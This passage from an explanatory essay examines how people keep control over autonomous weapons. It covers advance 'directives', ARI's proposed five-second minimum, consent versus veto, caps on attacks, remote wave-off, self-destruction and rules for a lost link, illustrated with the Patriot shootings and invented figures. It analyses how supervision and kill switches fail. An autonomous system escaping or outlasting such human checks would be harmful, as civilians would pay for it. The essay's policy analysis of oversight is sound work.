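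Devitt suggests that such a document might describe the system and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can cope with, the missions it may carry out and the legal obligations that apply. It might also state the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the commander. Devitt expects planners to spend as much effort on what a system will not do as on what it will. For example, they might have to decide whether an unmanned vessel should help stranded civilians if doing so reveals its position.

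The argument for this rests on what makes a person responsible. Devitt holds that responsibility requires a free decision, knowledge of the circumstances and the ability to act as one intends. Training can somewhat speed up practised reactions, but not deliberate reasoning. A supervisor with four seconds to veto a shot may therefore be less responsible for it than a commander who spent a week on the directive. People can also feel responsible for results that come much later, as a gardener does when harvesting what they planted six months before. A commander who signs off on an attack after seeing only part of the evidence has not properly authorised it, just as a patient's consent is doubtful if the doctors withheld information.

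Reports about Israel's Lavender system are a strong argument against treating a person's presence as proof of control. The Lieber Institute cites reports that, early in the Gaza war, operators spent about 20 seconds on each person the system had marked as a target. A human approved every strike, which is more than either side in Geneva would demand, but had little time to judge. A carefully prepared directive might well involve more real judgement.

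Devitt's argument is about who is answerable for a strike, but the dispute in Geneva is also about preventing wrong strikes. A directive could make clear which commander was responsible for civilian deaths that a single radio message would have prevented. Devitt proposes that an autonomous weapon should have a directive if the weapon is justified, but doesn't claim that a directive justifies it.

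### A flood nobody planned for

The hardest case for the proposal is an event that the directive does not cover. Suppose a drone without a link has two hours to find and attack rocket launchers in a valley. Its directive covers decoys, bad weather, crews who surrender and civilians on the roads. It also requires the drone to treat people riding on a launcher as soldiers, which is sensible because crews ride on their vehicles.

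Half an hour after the drone is launched, a dam bursts upstream. The crew of one launcher stops fighting and uses the vehicle to carry villagers to higher ground. The launcher is still military by nature, so even the ICRC's proposed limit on targets would not exclude it. But an attack would now kill the villagers, and someone ought to weigh their deaths against the value of destroying one launcher. The drone attacks because it has found a launcher of the right type, in the right area, with people on board.

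The planners could have added a rule that the drone must break off whenever the situation matches none of their scenarios. Devitt's scheme allows this, because the system is supposed to detect differences between what it finds and the data in the directive. The rule might work while the launcher is driving through water where the map shows a road. Once the launcher reaches dry ground, the rule would no longer apply, because everything the drone can sense fits a scenario the planners foresaw.

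Devitt acknowledges that there may be no general way for a program to recognise when its own judgement has become unreliable. If software identifies an enemy truck with 95% confidence, that figure measures how well the image fits what the software has learned. In fog, or in front of cardboard cut-outs, the software may be just as confident and wrong.

A cautious rule also stops attacks that should go ahead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that something unforeseen happens in 10 of 1,000 missions, and that the software detects it in 9 of them but raises a false alarm in 10% of the other 990. It will then break off 108 missions, only 9 of them for a good reason, and still attack wrongly in one. Commanders who lose 99 useful missions to false alarms will be tempted to relax the rule. They have less reason to do so if the drone can fly home and try again.

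Headquarters, meanwhile, may hear about the dam within minutes. Even without knowing about the villagers on the launcher, an officer there would have reason enough in the flood to suspend all attacks in the valley. A single order would suspend them, if the drone could receive it. The ability to intervene would then protect people whom the directive does not. But it too would fail to protect them if the dam burst seconds before impact, or if the news went to someone with no authority over the drone.

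The medical comparison supports the same conclusion. Devitt concedes that much evidence shows advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and patients can't foresee the choices that will arise. Devitt replies that autonomous systems, unlike people, can be restricted to a few functions and will not change their minds about the agreement. That would help prevent a system from departing from its instructions, but in the flood example the villagers die because the drone follows its instructions.

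Another difference is that a care directive usually guides a doctor or relative at the bedside who can see when the patient's situation is not the one the document describes. It informs that person's judgement, whereas a control directive for a drone without a link has to replace human judgement at the time. Soldiers can also abandon a plan that no longer fits. Devitt mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands in 1982, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster, and concludes from it that both commanders and autonomous systems have to be agile.

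A directive can still allow a person to intervene. Devitt describes the Bluebottle, an Australian surveillance vessel that crosses the ocean by itself but switches to remote operation when it needs human oversight, for example to avoid a collision. Planners could write a weapon's directive in a similar way, so that it covers the situations they can foresee and leaves the rest to a person. In the flooded valley, a drone that requested help only when it was uncertain would still have attacked the launcher, so headquarters would also need to be able to initiate contact with the drone.

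## Ways to keep the power to stop a weapon

Headquarters could have spared the villagers in the flooded valley if the drone had been able to receive an order. A radio link is one of several safeguards that designers and commanders can add. A safeguard can shorten the response delay, lengthen the time available or reduce the damage potential, but it helps only if it changes whichever of these is causing the problem. For example, a faster radio doesn't help if nobody is watching the weapon.

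### A five-second minimum

Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst at the American advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) describes the proposal more fully. The rule would give people more time to intervene but would not change the response delay.

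The figure comes partly from the driving experiments, which ARI interprets as showing that people can't build even minimal situation awareness in less than about three seconds, and that extra time helps little after about seven. It also comes from research on identifying friends and enemies in combat, in which people did worse when the positions on their displays were about ten seconds out of date. ARI treats ten seconds as the point at which waiting starts to have real drawbacks, and five as safely below it.

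Neither source supports five seconds very well. In the motorway experiment that ARI cites, people's understanding of the traffic was still improving well after seven seconds. The combat research concerns old information, but an operator who waits ten seconds in front of a display that keeps updating has newer information at the end of the wait.

ARI also cites the British Tornado shot down by a Patriot battery, and writes that the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds. If the RAF inquiry's figure of about a minute is right, the crew had roughly twelve times the proposed five-second minimum and still fired. ARI concedes that the case doesn't prove five seconds would have saved the aircraft.

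Five seconds may be enough to glance at the picture and the software's label, but not to call a soldier near the target or find out whether a bus has let its passengers off. In the invented distribution used earlier, where the median response takes 8 seconds, a supervisor with 3 seconds would stop a wrong attack about 2.5% of the time, and one with 5 seconds about 17%. Reaching 90% would take about 15 seconds. ARI calls its figure a minimum that commanders can raise, and accepts that time helps little without training and good displays.

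The rule also needs to specify whether the supervisor gets five seconds for each recommendation or whether the waiting periods can overlap. If 20 recommendations reach one supervisor at the same moment and their waiting periods overlap, the supervisor has an average of a quarter of a second for each.

ARI would exempt defences against incoming munitions, such as Trophy and the guns that shoot down rockets and mortar shells. Commanders could waive the rule for other missions if they notified Congress. Trophy needs an exemption, but whether an exemption applies can depend on how the machine classifies the target. In 2003 the Patriot software classified the two friendly aircraft it shot down as missiles, so an exemption for incoming missiles would presumably have covered both shootings.

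When the clock starts also matters. Before the second Patriot shooting, an officer ordered the launchers to ready without realising that this would let them fire. Under ARI's rule, the clock would have started with the machine's recommendation, so the five seconds could have run out before the officer gave the order. If the clock had started with that order, the crew would have seen a countdown and might have understood that a launch was coming.

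A Harpy doesn't send anyone a recommendation before it attacks, so although it could circle for five seconds before diving, its crew would not know. ARI responds that the rule would make semi-autonomous operation the norm, so a commander would need a waiver or an exemption to use a weapon like the Harpy. That requirement might make such weapons rarer, but the five-second delay would not contribute to this benefit.

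### When the supervisor is late

ARI describes its rule as keeping a human in the loop, but doesn't say what the weapon should do if nobody answers within the five seconds. A weapon that requires consent would keep waiting, while one that gives its supervisor only a veto would attack.

In an invented example, software makes 100 recommendations, 5 of which are wrong, and the supervisor answers too late in 10% of cases. The table compares a supervisor who recognises every error with one who accepts 65% of the errors, as the students in the 1999 flight experiment did.

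| Weapon and supervisor | Wrong attacks | Justified attacks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Consent, recognises every error | 0 | 9.5 |
| Veto, recognises every error | 0.5 | 0 |
| Consent, accepts 65% of errors | 2.9 | 9.5 |
| Veto, accepts 65% of errors | 3.4 | 0 |

Requiring consent prevents 0.5 wrong attacks per 100 recommendations, whether the supervisor is perfect or more realistic. That is every wrong attack with the perfect supervisor, but only about one in seven with the more realistic one. Consent prevents wrong attacks that go ahead because the supervisor responds too late, but not those the supervisor approves too easily.

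Whether a weapon should wait for consent depends on how bad a lost attack is compared with a wrong one. When the supervisor is late and 5% of recommendations are wrong, letting the weapon go ahead is better only if a wrong attack is less than 19 times as bad as a lost one. In the earlier example of the airliner and the missile, it is five times as bad, so the gun should fire if only lives are counted. Requiring consent is clearly better for a drone over a road, because losing an attack may mean only that the drone circles once more, while a wrong attack can kill a busload of people.

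A little experimental evidence favours requiring a person's consent over allowing only a veto. In 2002 Heath Ruff, S. Narayanan and Mark Draper had 12 people supervise up to four simulated unmanned aircraft. Those who had to consent to the computer's proposals had some clear performance advantages over those who could only veto them and those who did everything by hand. A laboratory study of 12 people can't show whether the same is true in air defence. Consent is also an imperfect check, since Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter reported in 2001 that airline pilots often approved a computer's proposed changes without noticing that these conflicted with their own goals.

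Many systems offer both rules, and crews can switch to the veto when too many missiles arrive at once. This seems sensible, but everyone has to know which rule is in force, and in the second Patriot shooting the officer apparently didn't know.

### Limits set in advance

People can also limit an attack before it starts, which reduces the damage it could do even if nobody is watching. The GGE on LAWS listed four such limits in its December 2025 draft: the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements a weapon may carry out by itself.

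A limit on duration helps mostly with target changes, because it keeps the last human check recent. But the weapon also finds fewer targets. A crew needs twelve ten-minute flights to cover two hours.

Limiting the area a weapon can search helps with both target changes and emergencies. Halving the search radius cuts the area to a quarter, so the weapon encounters far fewer objects and planners have a better chance of learning what is there. The limit fails if the weapon can no longer determine its position or if civilians enter the area after launch.

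Restricting the types of targets might have saved the Tornado. Criteria that fitted only Iraq's anti-radiation missiles could have excluded a descending jet, though they might also have let an unexpected missile through. This limit also depends on how well the software can tell one type of target from another.

All these limits lose force with time. Human Rights Watch (2025) told the expert group that their effectiveness depends on how far ahead people set them, because whoever uses the weapon has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage at the time of the attack. The objection is weaker for the fourth limit, because a cap on the number of attacks doesn't depend on a forecast. With a cap, the earlier formula becomes

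attacks before correction = number of weapons × the smallest of (cap, magazine, rate × delay)

With a cap of two, the 20-missile launcher from the earlier example stops after its second attack and waits for fresh authorisation.

| Response delay | Wrong attacks without a cap | Wrong attacks with a cap of two |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 5 | 2 |
| 90 seconds | 20 | 2 |
| Nobody ever intervenes | 20 | 2 |

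The cap still works if the radio has failed and the supervisor is asleep. No one has to understand the fault before the cap takes effect, just as no one had to understand why the futures market was falling in 2010 before trading was paused.

A cap on the number of attacks can't prevent the first error. Each of the Patriot shootings in 2003 was a single engagement, and a cap of two would have permitted both. A cap also doesn't limit the harm from each attack, so two large bombs may do more damage than 20 small missiles. Ten launchers with a cap of two each can still make 20 wrong attacks unless they share one cap, which requires them to communicate. Most attack drones can be used only once, so the useful limit for them is on how many a crew may launch before someone finds out what the first ones hit.

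Capping attacks at two per authorisation slows the launcher. If each fresh authorisation takes 15 seconds, the launcher needs 195 seconds to fire all its missiles instead of 60. That may be acceptable against trucks but would be disastrous for a ship under attack by a dozen missiles. Commanders in a hurry will also be tempted to authorise the next two attacks before seeing the results of the last two. Ten careless approvals would allow 20 wrong attacks, as many as with no cap.

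### Stopping and diverting

Without a way to stop a weapon after launch, the response delay is infinite, however quickly people notice a problem and decide to intervene. Several weapons let their operators intervene after launch. Operators of the Block IV Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy has used since 2004, can redirect it to a different target by satellite or have it circle while they decide. The Switchblade, a small American loitering munition, has a "wave-off" function that lets its operator break off an attack seconds before impact. The Harop's operator can do the same.

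Human Rights Watch points out that how much control a kill switch gives people depends on how much time they have left to use it. A wave-off therefore works best with a waiting period. If a drone waits 5 seconds before it dives and the operator can still call it off during the first 10 seconds of the dive, the operator has 15 seconds in all. In the invented distribution, that raises the chance of success from 17% to 90%. With a missile that nobody can recall, the operator has only the 5-second waiting period.

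Keeping a link to the weapon and calling off an attack both have drawbacks. A link needs equipment, its transmissions can reveal the weapon or its operator, and an intruder might misuse it. A drone that breaks off its attack still carries a live warhead, and if it can't land safely, its operator has to find somewhere harmless to crash it.

Other weapons stop by themselves. An aircraft's crew can set the area that the British Brimstone anti-tank missile may search, and the missile destroys itself if it finds no target there. SMArt 155 and BONUS artillery shells each release two submunitions, which scan the ground for vehicles as they fall and are built to explode in the air if they find none. The land-based Phalanx gun fires shells that burst in flight if they miss, so that fewer land intact on the town the gun is protecting.

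Self-destruction is an explosion, so it can hurt people below. Self-deactivation avoids the explosion because the weapon stops working, for example when its battery runs out, but it leaves explosives lying around. Lawmakers have often asked for both. The 2008 treaty against cluster munitions exempts shells like SMArt 155 only if, among other conditions, their submunitions can both self-destruct and self-deactivate electronically. The CCW's 1996 mine protocol requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. With a backup that deactivates the rest, no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

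These mechanisms reduce the damage a weapon can do, but only after the set time has passed. A mine that shuts down after a month does not protect someone who steps on it in the first week, and a two-hour timer does not protect passengers who board a bus after 35 minutes. This makes the "and/or" in the expert group's December draft important. The group asked states to ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in good time "and/or" that the weapon has a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. Read literally, "or" would let a state build a Harpy with a timer and no radio.

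In June, the US Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill with a stricter list of requirements, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Autonomous weapons would have to allow human supervision and include methods for intervention or termination and fail-safes for manual control. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Read strictly, a general duty to include methods of termination would rule out a weapon with no communications link, though lawyers could argue that a timer counts as one of those methods.

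### When the link fails

A remote stop works only while the weapon can receive the signal, so designers have to decide what the weapon does when it loses contact. If it stops, an enemy can defeat it with a jammer, but if it continues, jamming makes a supervised weapon fully autonomous. ARI says the loss of communications is the strongest operational argument for autonomy, but also creates the greatest risk of unintended attacks and escalation, because nobody can recall the weapon.

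The oldest rules on disabling a weapon after its release are in the Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines. It forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them, and it requires torpedoes to become harmless once they have missed.

Civilian drones that lose their control link are usually programmed to fly home. This reduces the potential damage and saves the aircraft, but it can fail. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland and did not return to base as programmed because of a software fault. It strayed into restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control. A year earlier, the crew of an armed American Reaper drone lost control of it over Afghanistan, and the Air Force sent a fighter to shoot it down before it could leave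 the country.

The risk of letting a weapon continue after it loses its link depends on how long it continues and what it is attacking. Suppose an enemy cuts the link on 40 of 100 flights after a person has chosen each target, and assume for illustration that 10% of targets stop being lawful each hour. If every drone that loses its link stops, the armed force loses 40 attacks. If they all continue and reach their targets ten minutes later, fewer than one of the 40 attacks will hit a target that is no longer lawful. If they continue for two hours, about seven will. Ten minutes would be much riskier if the target were a taxi that soldiers had borrowed, and almost free of risk if it were a bunker.

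A drone that loses its link could follow a graduated rule. It would first climb or circle to regain the link, which would cause little delay if a hill had blocked the signal. If that failed, it could continue for a few minutes against a target that a person had already checked, and otherwise go home or deactivate itself over empty ground. It would never start a new attack while the link was down. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive contained part of this rule. It barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from attacking, after losing communications, any target that an operator had not already selected. This provision did not cover weapons that were autonomous from the start.

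Under a graduated rule, jamming would still protect every target that nobody had checked before the link failed, including mobile rocket launchers that are killing people. Commanders facing such launchers will want an exception. Where practical, a relay aircraft or a fibre-optic cable eases this trade-off because fewer weapons lose contact with their operators.

### Displays, training and authority

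Letting operators stop the weapon without asking permission may be the cheapest way to shorten the response delay. In the launcher example, this would cut the wrong attacks from 20 to 5 with no new equipment. Operators would also make more unnecessary stops, which would be tolerable for a launcher aimed at trucks but dangerous for a weapon that is a ship's last defence.

Displays can help operators notice and understand a problem sooner. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested this in 2006 with pilots in a simulator who had a computer's advice on dealing with ice on the aircraft. Some pilots knew only the computer's overall reliability, while others saw its confidence change from moment to moment. The second group stalled less often and was more likely to reverse a wrong response. But confidence figures help only if they are lower when the software is more likely to be wrong. Software trained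 without examples of a certain kind of lorry may identify it as a launcher with high confidence.

ARI wants suppliers to fill some of that gap before the armed forces buy a system. They would provide a "model card" listing the gaps in the system's training data, its known failures and the situations in which nobody should use it. ARI gives the example of Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis system, which had been trained on footage of the Middle East. When Russia invaded Ukraine, Maven was of little use there until its developers added images of Ukraine. A crew that knows about such limits can better judge when to distrust the system, although the card can't warn of failures that nobody has discovered.

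Training works better when it includes system failures, which Patriot crews' training before 2003 did not. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 engineering students run a simulated plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Students who had seen the computer make mistakes during training checked its later advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could make them, though they still didn't always check enough.

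People are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. As a targeting system improves, its supervisors could therefore miss a larger share of its mistakes because they stop expecting them. In later experiments, short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback reduced the misses. Airports use a similar method, projecting fictional weapons into the X-ray images of real bags.

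An armed force could likewise insert false recommendations during a supervisor's quiet hours. It would have to make sure that no weapon could act on them and that no crew dismissed a real missile as a drill. The flight, plant and picture-search experiments all used civilian tasks, so weapon crews would probably benefit too, but how much is uncertain.

The Senate committee's draft would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. Such a record might have spread the Jordan battery's warning about false missile tracks in 2003, but it would not help anyone respond faster the first time a given kind of fault occurred.

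### Emergencies and target changes compared

Emergencies and target changes call for partly different safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it changes | In an emergency | After a target change | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-second minimum | Lengthens time available | Helps if the error is obvious on the display | Rarely helps, because news takes longer | Exempts missile defence; useless if no one is watching |
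| Consent for each attack | Lowers damage potential | Prevents attacks while the supervisor is silent | Helps if the supervisor has heard the news | Loses attacks; people approve errors |
| Limit on duration | Lowers damage potential | Ends a fault eventually | Helps a great deal | Finds fewer targets |
| Limit on area | Lowers damage potential | Keeps a fault local | Helps if the area stays free of civilians | Finds fewer targets |
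| Limit on target types | Lowers damage potential | Fails if the software misidentifies the target | Helps if the permitted types rarely change status | Spares some real threats |
| Cap of two attacks | Lowers damage potential | Stops a run of errors after the second | Can't save the first target | Slows defence against many missiles |
| Remote stop or diversion | Makes the response delay finite | Helps if someone notices in time | The best remedy for unexpected news | Needs a working link |
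| Self-destruction or self-deactivation | Lowers damage potential | Works without a link, but only at the set time | Helps after a ceasefire, often late | Debris and duds |
| Graduated rule for a lost link | Lowers damage potential | Prevents new attacks in silence | Limits how old a human check can be | Rewards jamming to some extent |
| Authority to stop without asking | Shortens response delay | Helps most when seconds count | Lets whoever hears the news act on it | More unnecessary stops |
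| Displays, training and drills | Shorten response delay | Help with failures that instructors foresaw | Help only if the display carries outside news | Skills fade without practice |
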